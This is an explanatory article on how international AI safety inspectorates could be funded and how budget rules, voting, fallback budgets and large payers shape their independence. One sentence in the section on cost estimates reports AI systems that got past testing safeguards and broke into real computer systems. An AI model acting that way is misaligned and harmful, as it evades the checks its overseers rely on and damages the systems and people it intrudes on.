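# Budget control and funding independence for international AI safety bodies

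## International AI safety bodies and how an international budget is made

An international AI safety body is an organisation that several states set up to assess, test or inspect advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or to respond when it causes harm. Its money comes mostly from member governments and possibly from the companies whose products it examines. If the governments that propose, approve and pay for its budget are also those it may criticise, they can use the budget to punish an unwelcome finding without disputing it. But member states can make a case for controlling the budget, since their taxpayers provide the money and the budget is one of their few ways to correct a wasteful or mistaken organisation.

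### What the bodies would do, and which exist

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible tasks into four kinds of institution. Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such institutions would oversee. A commission on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) would bring experts to a common view of risks and benefits, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. A governance organisation, modelled on the international bodies for civil aviation and nuclear energy, would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly check compliance. A joint safety project would gather researchers and computing power, as CERN, the European physics laboratory, does for particle physics. The fourth would spread access to AI in poorer countries. *A Financial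 Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Justin Curl, 2024) adds crisis response. This would mean holding widely used models to stricter standards, so that one failure does not spread through hospitals, banks and airports at once, and dealing with large cyberattacks or biological weapons that AI helped to make.

Some of this exists as of December 2026. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts began a three-year term in February, as Mills (2026) reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. National AI safety institutes exchange information through a loose network that doesn't require consensus. The long-established standards organisations ISO and IEC write technical standards for AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, gained 29 founding members in July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on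 establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Inspection is still only a proposal. No worldwide body has the right to test a model against its developer's will, and a treaty to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, exists only as a draft by researchers.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

The most prominent request for an inspecting body came on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories at launch were the president of the European Commission and leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They asked companies for mandatory testing before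 release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks, and they asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

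Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to take up the idea, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Some leaders of the companies it would examine had already asked for something similar. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told leaders of the G7 group of large, rich democracies that the world needs a forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

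The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to both *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Their absence affects funding as well as reach, because under the current UN scale these six states together owe more than half of the UN's regular budget. A body that copied the scale and opened without them would have to raise that share elsewhere or operate without it.

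Staying off the list did not always mean opposition. The Jakarta Post noted that President Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. But the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. In November the French presidency (the Élysée) published its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists the September appeal among the groundwork for cooperation and commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

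Countries disagree about how far the United Nations should be involved. On 25 November, a UN General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The president of the European Commission had signed the September appeal two months earlier. Supporting an institution with a UN link therefore does not necessarily mean supporting a particular UN text, let alone a UN budget.

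The appeal is not binding, and it does not create an agency, set thresholds or require testing, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Governments would have to negotiate all of that. The appeal also does not mention a budget or who would vote on one.

### What such a body might cost

Curl noted in October 2024 that proposals for AI organisations seldom dealt with funding, though some implied total budgets above $100 billion. To fill that gap, Curl grouped the yearly budgets of 20 existing international organisations by function and used them to estimate what an AI organisation with the same function might cost. Budgets vary greatly by function. The IPCC runs on about $10 million a year, while the states behind the International Space Station spend $3 billion.

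| Function | Curl's estimate per year | Difficulty that Curl names |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | Forecasts of AI progress vary widely and rest on judgement |
| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million | States resist giving up decisions to a central body |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | There are many developers, and leading states have little reason to defer |
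| Crisis response and systemic risk | $100 million to $1 billion | Harms differ by sector, and existing agencies often know the sector better |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | Companies can outbid governments for chips and researchers |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1 billion to $10 billion | Companies guard their models, and some regions lack reliable internet |

These are order-of-magnitude ranges, with the top of each ten times the bottom, and Curl calls the existing budgets imperfect proxies. For instance, the IPCC publishes assessments every five to seven years, and a scientific panel on AI would have to report far more often. It also could not rely as heavily on unpaid volunteers. For enforcement, Curl thinks politics is a larger obstacle than money.

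The figures are also more than two years old and predate the UN panel's first term, the Shanghai agreement and the September appeal. Signatories of the appeal pointed to AI systems that had recently got past testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. An inspectorate that tests such systems needs stronger containment than anyone was budgeting for in 2024. This is a reason to use the upper part of the enforcement range, though how far up is a guess.

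The example used here is an invented inspectorate with a regular budget of $200 million a year. The regular budget is the one that member states adopt together for an organisation's core work. This figure is well inside Curl's range for enforcing standards. Curl puts the budget of the United Kingdom's AI safety institute at £100 million, or about $132 million, without saying how many years the sum covers. The American institute had only $10 million, but it concentrated on evaluating models, while the British one did everything from standards to research grants. An inspectorate with duties in many countries could plausibly cost more than either.

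Suppose the body has 480 posts, each costing $250,000 a year including salary, pension and overheads. Staff would then cost $120 million. Computing might take another $40 million, somewhat more than the $30 million a year that Curl reports for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that trains its own models. The remaining $40 million would cover secure premises, travel, information systems and administration. Curl counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products rest, so the body would have between ten and eleven staff per company. That is enough for regular inspection, but not generous. The budget amounts are all assumptions, but the rules that follow use shares and percentages, so they would work the same way at $100 million or $400 million.

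### Where the money comes from

An assessed contribution is a payment that every member owes under the founding treaty. A table or formula called the scale of assessment divides the regular budget among the members, usually taking some account of national income. If the scale gives a large member a share of 22 per cent, that member owes the example body $44 million a year, while a very small member with a share of 0.01 per cent owes $20,000. Neither may choose to skip a year, although either may in practice pay late.

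A voluntary contribution is a payment that a government or another donor chooses to make and may stop. Some organisations depend almost entirely on these payments. Curl reports that they made up 95 per cent of the International Organization for Migration's 2024 budget. Donors often earmark their contributions, which means they require the money to be spent on a named purpose. The requirement may be loose, such as that a health agency buy vaccines, or tight, such as that it buy coronavirus vaccines from the donor's own factories. If one government gives the example body $50 million on top of the regular budget to test what AI can do in cyberattacks, total income rises to $250 million, and that government has chosen the purpose of a fifth of it.

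Own revenue is income the organisation earns from fees, levies, sales or investments. According to Curl's figures, the International Telecommunication Union covered 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget by selling publications and charging for services such as registering radio frequencies. An AI inspectorate could charge companies for audits, but it would then depend less on governments and more on the firms it audits.

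### The budget cycle

It takes well over a year to plan, collect, spend and audit one year's money. If the example body budgets by the calendar year, its staff would start work on the 2030 budget early in 2029, and the auditors would finish auditing it around the middle of 2031. The details differ between organisations, but most follow much the same order.

The secretariat, or permanent staff, drafts the budget. Each department submits its requests, and the executive head, who may be called the director-general or secretary-general, trims them to a total that the members might accept. The head can make these cuts without a public vote, so if the testing department asks for a new laboratory and the head leaves it out, the members may never learn of the request. The governments that contribute the most also have some influence over the draft, because they tell the head early what total they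 will tolerate. They commonly demand zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same cash figure. With inflation at 3 per cent, a budget frozen at $200 million buys almost $6 million less after one year.

The draft then goes to a committee, which in some organisations is a small group of elected experts and in others a meeting of national delegates. At the United Nations, an advisory committee of experts elected by the General Assembly reviews the Secretary-General's proposal before the member states negotiate over it. Such a committee can generally only recommend changes, but its members know the budget tables better than most delegates do, and the cuts they recommend are hard to reverse. They can also delay the budget by asking for more information. In the example body, the committee might propose abolishing 40 posts, which would save $10 million and bring the draft to $190 million.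 Choosing whether to cut those posts from the translation service or from the inspectors is a policy decision, even if it appears in a table of staff numbers.

The governing body, which may be a full assembly of member states or a smaller council, approves the budget. Delegates can adopt the draft, raise or lower it, move money between programmes, or withhold part of it until the executive head has answered a question. If members decide by consensus, a single state can hold up the whole budget over one paragraph, but under majority voting it needs allies. If the new year begins without a decision, the organisation operates on a fallback budget, which is whatever its rules allow it to spend in the meantime. Last year's total is a tolerable fallback. With no fallback at all, the head may lack the authority to pay salaries in January, so delaying the budget gives a state as much leverage as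 voting against it.

Suppose that the members restore the 40 posts and adopt the full $200 million. The secretariat then applies the scale and sends out the bills. A member that lost the vote in the assembly can now reduce the body's cash on its own by paying late, paying in part or refusing to pay. The unpaid sums become arrears, and the body runs short of cash even though its budget is still $200 million. The example body spends close to $17 million a month, so if the member with the 22 per cent share sends nothing, the missing $44 million equals more than two and a half months of work. A working capital fund, which is a cash reserve for such gaps, gives the head some time. Payments can also be late without any hostile intent, because many finance ministries run on a different calendar from the organisation's.

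During the year, the executive head releases money to departments in portions. Financial rules commonly let the head shift modest sums within a programme but require the members' consent for larger moves between programmes. If cash is short, the head can freeze recruitment, postpone a purchase of computing time or cancel travel, which in an inspectorate means cancelling inspections. The head also chooses which developer the inspectors visit next, within the approved programme. Donors of earmarked money have influence too, because staff tend to move towards their projects when the regular budget runs short of cash.

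After the books close, auditors check whether the accounts are accurate and whether staff followed the rules. Many also judge whether the organisation got value for money. Internal auditors work inside the secretariat. The governing body usually appoints the external auditor, which is often a member state's national audit office. Auditors cannot cut or redirect a budget, but their findings reach the delegates who will vote on a later one. If the auditors report that inspections cost more than planned, a hostile member can cite this as a respectable reason to ask for fewer inspections.

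These stages overlap from one year to the next. In May 2030, the example body's auditors are checking the 2029 accounts, its inspectors are spending the 2030 budget, and its executive head is preparing the 2031 draft. If the inspectors publish a harsh report that month on a laboratory in a large member state, that state may still owe its contribution for the current year, and its delegates will have next year's draft by the end of the summer.

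## What financial independence means

An AI safety body is financially independent of a state, company or group to the extent that the other party cannot use the body's income to prevent, change or punish what it reports. Financial independence is rarely all or nothing. Völkerrechtsblog's *Balancing Act* (2025) describes the wider autonomy of international organisations in a similar way, as a matter of degree with many dimensions. Judging a body's financial independence therefore requires asking whom it is independent of and how that party could apply pressure.

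### From whom, and through which lever

Four kinds of actor could put pressure on an AI inspectorate. The members together adopt its regular budget, so it can never be wholly independent of them, although the rules can make it hard for them to agree on a cut. A single large payer can do damage on its own. The host state may contribute little cash but provide the headquarters building, the guards and the tax exemptions. The companies under inspection could also apply pressure if they pay fees or lend the inspectors computing power.

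| Lever | What it might look like in the example body | Who can use it most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the budget | Members cut the total by 10 per cent, or $20 million, which would pay for 80 posts | The members together, or one state if the budget needs consensus |
| Division among tasks | The total stays at $200 million, but $20 million moves from inspections to training courses | The members together, or donors who pay only for what they like |
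| Timing of payment | The member with a 22 per cent share pays its $44 million in November and not in January | One large payer |
| Conditions on use | A company lends computing power that the inspectors may not use to test its own newest model | Donors, companies and the host state |

Removing one way of controlling a body through its budget leaves the others in place. If a treaty guaranteed the example body $200 million every year, its members could still move the inspection money to the training courses.

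Japan used the first lever on its own in 2007, when the parties to the UN convention against desertification met in Madrid. *Follow the Money* (2024), a study of how states finance environmental secretariats, recounts that Japan's delegate, on instructions from the capital, rejected a draft budget with a 5 per cent increase in the closing session, after many delegates had left. Japan insisted on zero nominal growth. Because the convention decides by consensus, this refusal blocked the secretariat's next two-year budget. The parties had to hold an extra meeting in New York, where they agreed on a 4 per cent increase after Spain offered to cover €185,000 of it. Japan apparently wanted to set a precedent for other environmental budgets, not to punish anyone for a finding, but a state with a grievance could have used the same rule.

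### Three inspectorates

Suppose an inspectorate receives $400 million a year, all of it from the state whose laboratories it inspects, and the state decides each autumn whether to renew the money. The inspectorate can hire whom it likes and buy all the computing time it needs, but that state controls its entire budget. The state may never have to cut the budget to influence the inspectorate, because staff who expect a renewal decision in October will hesitate to publish a damaging report in September. The inspectorate could still be independent of the AI companies, which is useful if the state wants the truth about them.

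A second inspectorate has only $20 million a year, but a treaty guarantees the money for ten years, fixes the payment dates and attaches no conditions. It is financially independent but very weak, because eighty posts would use up its whole income and leave nothing for computing. It could also lose its independence over time, because it will be tempted to borrow computing from the companies, which can then withdraw it.

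The third has $200 million a year from sixty donors, none of whom sets conditions. If they all give the same amount, each pays about $3.3 million, and the inspectorate would lose only some 13 posts if one left. But if five of them pay 60 per cent, they give $24 million each on average, and the inspectorate would lose 96 posts if one of those five left. Even without setting conditions, donors could still exert pressure through how much they pay and when. Several might also leave together, for example if they were allies of a state that the inspectors had criticised. The number of donors therefore matters less than the largest donor's share and how likely others are to follow if it leaves.

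### Freedom of action, audit and rules on paper

Financial independence is only one part of the staff's freedom to act. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes discretion, the leeway that states deliberately grant, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once the states' controls are in place. The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for specific results. A guaranteed income would not have stopped that pressure, nor would it help an AI inspectorate that needed a government's permission for every visit.

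A financially independent body can still be audited. When an external auditor checks the accounts and reports to the governing body, no single payer gains influence. Payers can gain influence when they demand audits and investigations of their own. Miranda Hita (2025), in *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations*, examined such demands across 28 organisations for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit. Some agreements let a donor freeze its money as soon as it learns of suspected misconduct, and some donors invite the organisation's staff to report misconduct directly to them. No organisation seemed to have a system for telling its governing body about the most significant of these conditions. Donors may be acting in good faith, since their own laws often require such checks. But if an AI safety body accepted a clause that let donors freeze money on suspicion, a government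 that its inspectors had criticised could stop paying because of an accusation alone.

Formal rules can overstate a body's financial independence. Under the UN Charter, a two-thirds majority of the General Assembly can adopt a binding budget, so no single state can veto it. In 1986, however, the United States announced that it would withhold part of its assessed contribution until a committee that reviews the UN's programmes changed its budget procedures. The committee then formalised its practice of deciding by consensus, as Völkerrechtsblog recounts, although the Charter's voting rule did not change.

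Studies of national regulators disagree about how closely independence in practice follows independence in law. *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues, 2024) contrasts Hanretty and Koop's finding that legal independence is an important determinant of independence in practice with Maggetti's finding that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A founding treaty is therefore some evidence of how independent an AI body would be, but one would also want to know which funders pay late and what the staff have stopped proposing.

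### Why states delegate and keep hold of the money

Principal-agent theory, which political scientists took largely from economics, describes what happens when one party, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act on its behalf. Hawkins and colleagues apply it to states and international organisations. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can revoke. States delegate when they expect the benefits to exceed the agency losses, meaning the harm from unwanted actions by the agent plus the cost of drawing up the contract and supervising the agent. These unwanted actions, called slack, are mainly shirking, where the agent puts in little effort, and slippage, where it shifts policy away from what the principal wants and towards its own preferences.

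Principals try to limit slack by screening agents before appointing them, monitoring them and imposing sanctions. A regular budget vote helps with both monitoring and sanctions, since the secretariat has to disclose its plans to get its money. *Follow the Money* treats budget decisions in environmental organisations as an accountability mechanism, though a delayed one, because many of the budgets run for two years. It also finds that states often restrict spending when they think a secretariat has overreached. Wanting to keep control of the money is therefore normal in any delegation and does not show that a state has something to hide.

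The theory also suggests a limit to how much independence states will grant. According to Hawkins and colleagues, delegation becomes less likely as states' preferences diverge, or when the voting rules do not reflect the distribution of power. A state that owes 22 per cent of the example body's budget but has only one of a hundred votes has a reason to stay out. If the treaty removes every means of financial pressure, the largest payers may not join.

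However, the theory fits an inspectorate awkwardly because its principals are also among those it inspects. Suppose it truthfully reports that a laboratory in a large member state has released a dangerous model. The members collectively asked for such reports, but that state may regard this one as slippage. If the state then withholds its contribution, it is obstructing a task the group assigned rather than disciplining its agent. Hawkins and colleagues note that states have empowered some organisations to impose sanctions on members to strengthen treaty commitments. Such commitments are weaker if each state keeps its own means of escaping them.

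The companies cannot grant or revoke the inspectorate's authority, so under this definition they are third parties, not principals. A fee or a loan of equipment would give them influence over the inspectorate without any of the responsibility that comes with delegation.

Work on financial regulators describes a similar temptation within a single country. In *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) pamphlet, Quintyn and Taylor (2004) argue that politicians dislike closing a failing bank because it is unpopular, even when delay makes the eventual loss larger. The pamphlet divides a regulator's independence into four dimensions: freedom to set rules, freedom to supervise and penalise individual banks, secure tenure for its leaders outside the government hierarchy, and a budget that politicians cannot use to pressure it. Treating the budget separately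 matters because a regulator could have the first three and still lose its examiners to a spending cut. If the money must come from the government, Quintyn and Taylor want the agency to propose and justify the amount, using objective criteria tied to market developments.

Their evidence is stronger for independence in general than for budgetary independence. They describe Indonesian supervisors who hesitated to act against banks with links to the Suharto family, and South Korean institutions that a ministry supervised weakly before the 1997 crisis, but they mention no budget cuts in either case. A later paper, which Codera's *Regulatory and supervisory independence across the world* summarises, scored countries' bank supervisors on institutional, regulatory and budgetary independence and found that higher scores went with greater financial stability. Because the score combines all three,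 it cannot show how much budgetary independence contributed.

### What studies of secretariats have measured

The most direct evidence on how funding affects international staff concerns their contracts. Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, tracked funding and personnel in 15 UN agencies over time. When voluntary contributions rose, staff numbers rose afterwards. But the more an agency depended on voluntary contributions as a share of its income, the more it reduced its proportion of permanent staff in the following years, which Ege and Bauer interpret as an adaptation to insecure income. An inspector whose short contract depends on the next voluntary contribution plausibly has more to lose from an unwelcome report than a permanent colleague does. This is an inference, because the study measured contracts and not what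 staff wrote.

Other researchers have tried to score autonomy as a whole. Bauer and colleagues add up eight equally weighted indicators, each scored between 0 and 1. Only one concerns the source of income. It considers only an organisation's largest source, and rates self-financing as high, mandatory contributions as medium and voluntary contributions as low. An agency with 51 per cent of its income from mandatory contributions therefore gets the same mark as one with 100 per cent. The indicator also suits inspectorates badly, since one funded by fees from the companies it inspected would get the top mark.

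The same researchers compared these scores for nine secretariats with what 124 interviewees said about how they worked, and found no dominant link between formal autonomy and behaviour. Staff of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), which scores low, said that it depends on funding from some twenty countries, but that they would take positions that clash with the interests of key donors. At the International Labour Organization, whose formal position is much stronger, staff mostly waited for requests, and one said "we are the pen holders, we do as told". So secure funding does not make officials bold, and some will speak out without it. But people's accounts of their own courage are weak evidence. According to one official, the refugee agency also criticises a government in public only after it has tried every private channel, and an inspectorate with a duty to publish could not work that way.

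Ege, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter*, went on to ask whether autonomy affects decisions. They reconstructed 17 decisions in the UN agencies for food, health, labour and culture. They counted a secretariat as influential if it had a clear preference, worked for it and got at least part of it into the final text, which happened in 11 cases. They then looked for combinations of conditions that regularly went with influence. Being able to form its own view helped a secretariat when an issue was either technically complex or politically contested. When an issue was both, secretariats without that ability could succeed too. Formal powers, staff numbers and money, which they combined into one condition, appeared largely irrelevant.

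This finding is evidence against the idea that secure funding is enough to produce influence, but it provides little evidence about whether an inspectorate could survive angering a funder. The study measured influence over policy texts, and none of the four agencies combined a strong capacity to form its own view with strong powers and resources. Money may also matter indirectly. The study's measure of a secretariat's capacity to form its own view includes the share of permanent staff, which Ege and Bauer found shrank as voluntary funding grew. Neither study tests the whole chain from funding through contracts to influence.

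### Whether an independent body would answer to anybody

If payers cannot hurt an inspectorate, they may also be unable to correct it. Members would have to keep paying even if its staff were slow, treated one country's companies more harshly than another's, or clung to a mistaken theory of which models are dangerous. Quintyn and Taylor acknowledge that an independent agency might pursue its own agenda against the wishes of the political majority. Völkerrechtsblog compares autonomy and control to a seesaw, on which members lose control whenever the organisation gains autonomy.

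Quintyn and Taylor deny that there is a trade-off between independence and accountability. They argue that accountability makes independence workable, and they would secure it through a clear legal mandate, published objectives, review by the courts, fixed rules for dismissing the leaders and open decisions. An agency must also answer for its budget, either beforehand, when politicians approve the money, or afterwards, through a review of its accounts. A review afterwards allows members to find and expose waste without threatening the inspectors' income for the next year. A companion IMF pamphlet adds that accountability arrangements should prevent any single stakeholder from gaining undue influence or control. A large payer gains such influence when it withholds money on its own.

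Quintyn and Taylor observe that independent regulators usually try to learn what political leaders want and anticipate their reactions, which they call a type of self-censorship. They offer this as reassurance that such agencies do not act without restraint. But in an AI inspectorate that has to report on its members' own laboratories, the same habit could keep a finding from being published.

The reply also assumes a legislature and courts, and an international body has no close equivalent of either. Its members would have to write substitutes into the treaty, such as a right to dismiss the executive head for stated causes, an external auditor and a procedure for companies to appeal against a finding. Publishing results would help, since outside experts could then check the inspectors' reasoning. But some results could not safely be published because they would reveal trade secrets or show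 how to misuse a model, and a financial audit would not show whether a test was any good. The members could instead have a second team with security clearance repeat a sample of the tests. If the example body spent its entire $40 million computing budget on tests, repeating one in twenty would cost about $2 million a year in computing, plus the team's salaries.

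## The executive's power to propose the budget

The executive head usually has the right to draft the budget (proposal power), and the member states have the right to adopt, amend or reject it (approval power). If the members reject the draft, they get the fallback budget, which may suit them even less. A head who knows how much they dislike the fallback can propose a larger budget than most of them want.

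### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out this idea for American local government. Their typical case is a school district where a superintendent or board proposes next year's spending and the residents vote yes or no. They assume that only the proposer, whom they call the setter, can make a proposal. The setter knows each voter's preferences and wants the largest budget that can pass. Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level. Everyone votes, nobody trades votes, and there is only one ballot. If the proposal fails, a rule that the setter cannot change determines spending, for example by setting it at zero or at last year's figure.

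A voter with an ideal budget *m* and a lower fallback *q* will accept any figure from *q* up to some point above *m*. If the voter minds overspending and underspending equally, that point is 2*m* − *q*, which is as far above the ideal as the fallback is below it. Romer and Rosenthal prove, without assuming this symmetry, that a lower fallback never reduces the approved budget and often raises it.

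Suppose the example body is still growing towards its $200 million. It spent $80 million last year and may spend $80 million again if the members adopt nothing. The executive head wants $150 million. The decisive member, with as many members wanting more as wanting less, wants $100 million. If the members can only say yes or no, the head cannot get $150 million, because that is $50 million from the decisive member's ideal and the fallback is only $20 million from it. But the head can get $120 million, which the decisive member likes exactly as much as the fallback. (The model assumes that an indifferent voter says yes. A careful head would ask for $119 million.)

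If the members can amend the draft freely, someone will move to replace $120 million with $100 million, which a majority prefers to any other figure. If they cannot amend it and the fallback is zero, the decisive member would accept anything up to $200 million, so the head gets the full $150 million. Any fallback of $50 million or less would have the same effect.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one the voters will approve, even though the best size for the new bridge, judged by costs and benefits, is the same in every case.

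Consensus changes the result again, because the head then has to satisfy the most reluctant member. If that member wants $85 million and the fallback is $80 million, the head can get at most $90 million. If that member wants only $70 million, it will block any rise above the fallback. The head has no reason to propose a cut, so the budget stays at $80 million.

In each of these cases the head wanted $150 million, but the budget ranged from $80 million to $150 million. The right to draft the budget can therefore give the head little power or a great deal, depending on who may amend the draft, how many members must agree and what happens if they don't. Existing treaties combine these rules in quite different ways.

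The head can also use proposal power to keep the budget below what members want. The original model leaves this out because its setter always wants a larger budget. Suppose the head is afraid of a large contributor and wants only $90 million, while the decisive member still wants $100 million. A take-it-or-leave-it draft at $90 million passes easily because the decisive member prefers it to the fallback. This case is more worrying for an inspectorate, because members would lose inspections that most of them were willing to fund.

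These figures depend on the model's assumptions. If the decisive member minds each million of overspending twice as much as each million of underspending, the head can get $110 million instead of $120 million. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. That structure may not fit an international body, whose delegates meet every year, trade votes across subjects and often hide what they would accept.

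A right to amend can give delegates less control than the model implies. In December 2025 the UN's budget committee was working through some 774 amendments to a draft resolution on a $3.2 billion budget, as Lynch (2025) reported for the news site Devex. An analyst at the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, warned in the article that there was too little time to negotiate line by line. Delegates who run out of time tend to leave most of the draft unchanged, so even when they can amend it freely, the drafter probably keeps control of the lines they don't have time to contest.

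### Who gains from each fallback budget

The fallback deserves as much attention in a treaty as the voting rule. The table below shows why, again using a budget of $80 million last year and a head who wants $150 million. The middle column assumes a majority vote without amendments, with a decisive member who wants $100 million. The right-hand column assumes consensus and one state that wants the body closed, perhaps because the inspectors have criticised that state's laboratories.

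| Fallback if members adopt nothing | Majority vote, no amendments | Consensus, with one state that wants closure |
|---|---|---|
| No spending at all | $150 million | Nothing |
| Three quarters of last year's budget | $140 million | $60 million |
| Last year's cash figure | $120 million | $80 million |
| Last year's figure plus 3 per cent inflation | $117.6 million | $82.4 million |
| The executive's own draft | $150 million | $150 million |

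A fallback of zero, under which the body gets no money unless members agree on a budget, strengthens the head's bargaining position only against members who need the body. Those members will pay almost anything reasonable to keep it open, which is why Romer and Rosenthal warn that "zero-base" budgeting, in which an agency must justify its whole budget afresh, can strengthen the agency it was meant to discipline. But a state that wants the body gone loses nothing from a deadlock, and if it has a veto, it can cut off the body's funding by blocking the budget. An AI inspectorate should expect to have at least one such member sooner or later, so a zero fallback is a poor choice for it, even though it might get a popular agency a bigger budget.

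Automatically continuing last year's budget removes this danger but slows the budget's growth. If the cash amount stays the same, the rule mainly favours members who want a freeze, because they need only block a decision. At 3 per cent inflation, the body would then lose about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years. Adjusting the fallback budget for inflation protects the body's existing work and leaves members to negotiate over new work.

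Continuation also makes budget increases hard to reverse. If the head gets $120 million this year, that becomes next year's fallback. The decisive member still wants $100 million, but if only the head can make proposals, no cut will reach the vote. At 3 per cent inflation, a frozen $120 million would take about six years to shrink to roughly $100 million in today's money. The members can avoid being stuck with the higher budget by keeping a right to propose cuts, though under consensus any one of them could still block a cut.

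The executive has the most power under the rule in the last row of the table, where the draft takes effect unless the members agree on something else. Under majority voting with free amendment, the members could still cut the budget to $100 million. If changes required consensus, a single member that preferred the draft could block the cut. Large payers would be unlikely to sign a treaty that combined this default with consensus.

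### What only the agency knows about costs

Romer and Rosenthal took their budget-maximising setter from the economist William Niskanen, who described a second source of power in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). An agency knows what its work costs, but the politicians who pay for it mostly know only roughly what the work is worth to them. The agency can therefore offer a single package of work for a single total budget, and the politicians cannot tell whether a smaller package would have been a better deal.

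Suppose an inspection costs the example body $400,000. The first inspection of the year is worth $700,000 to the members, and each further one is worth $3,000 less, because the inspectors visit the most dangerous laboratories first. The members would do best with 100 inspections for $40 million, since the hundredth is worth about what it costs. Two hundred inspections would cost $80 million and be worth roughly the same amount to them in total. If the head can present 200 inspections as the only workable programme, the members have no reason to refuse, and they end up no better off than with no inspections. This doubling of the efficient amount is Niskanen's best-known result, and it depends on straight-line assumptions like these.

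Critics have attacked both halves of the argument. Romer and Rosenthal cite Breton and Wintrobe (1975) and Margolis (1975) against the assumption that officials in general want the largest possible budget. Breton and Wintrobe also pointed out that politicians can buy information. Paying auditors and analysts is worthwhile until another dollar of checking saves less than a dollar of waste. In an AI inspectorate, the members could compare the head's figures with what national safety institutes pay for similar tests, but they could not do this for tests that only the inspectorate runs.

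Romer and Rosenthal reply on the first point that a superintendent may sincerely think the service important, and that the model assumes only a setter who wants more spending than the voters do. This is a fair defence, though it gives up much of Niskanen's picture of the self-serving official. It also doesn't cover executives who propose cuts. After losing the United States as its top donor, the World Health Organization proposed a base budget of $4.27 billion for 2026–2027, 14 per cent below the previous one, according to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO's 2026-2027 budget proposal*. Its leaders may still have wanted more money, but they had little use for a budget that nobody would fund.

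### The climate secretariat's scenarios

The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) offers a rough test of the model. The convention's members decide by consensus, and the executive secretary must send them a draft two-year budget at least 90 days before the conference that adopts it. UNFCCC's *Programme budget for the biennium 2026–2027* (2025) presents the three scenarios that the members required: zero nominal growth; zero real growth, which adds rising costs; and "actual needs", which would pay for all essential and long-term work that the members have ordered. It also gives the figure that the executive secretary recommends.

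The next table compares that round with the previous one. The figures for the previous round come from UNFCCC's *Programme budget for the biennium 2024–2025* and exclude a 7 per cent allowance for future inflation.

| Millions of euros for two years | 2024–2025 round | 2026–2027 round |
|---|---|---|
| Previous budget | 62.3 | 74.1 |
| Zero nominal growth | 62.3 | 73.9 |
| Zero real growth | Not in the original abstract; members requested it during the talks | 75.0 |
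| Executive secretary's proposal | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| Actual needs | 122.6 | 109.8 |
| Adopted | 74.1 | 81.5 |

The secretariat got 58 per cent of the increase it had proposed in the first round and 41 per cent in the second. In both rounds, the most reluctant members seem to have set the limit. In June 2025, governments meeting in Bonn told the secretariat to draw up versions with increases of about 10 and 19 per cent, according to Climate Home News' *Bonn bulletin*. Britain wanted the full 24 per cent and offered 19 as a compromise, while Saudi Arabia said it had no mandate to go above 10. A day later, Climate Home News reported that China had taken the same position as Saudi Arabia. The members settled on 10 per cent. China's share of this budget was 19.5 per cent and Saudi Arabia's was 1 per cent, so under consensus a small contributor could block a larger increase as effectively as a large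 contributor could.

Two years earlier, it was the European Union that limited the increase in the UN's climate budget. Three people in the room told Climate Home News that the EU would not go above €74 million (*UN's climate work at risk, after EU limits budget increase*). An EU spokesperson confirmed that the EU had supported a 19 per cent increase "together with other Parties".

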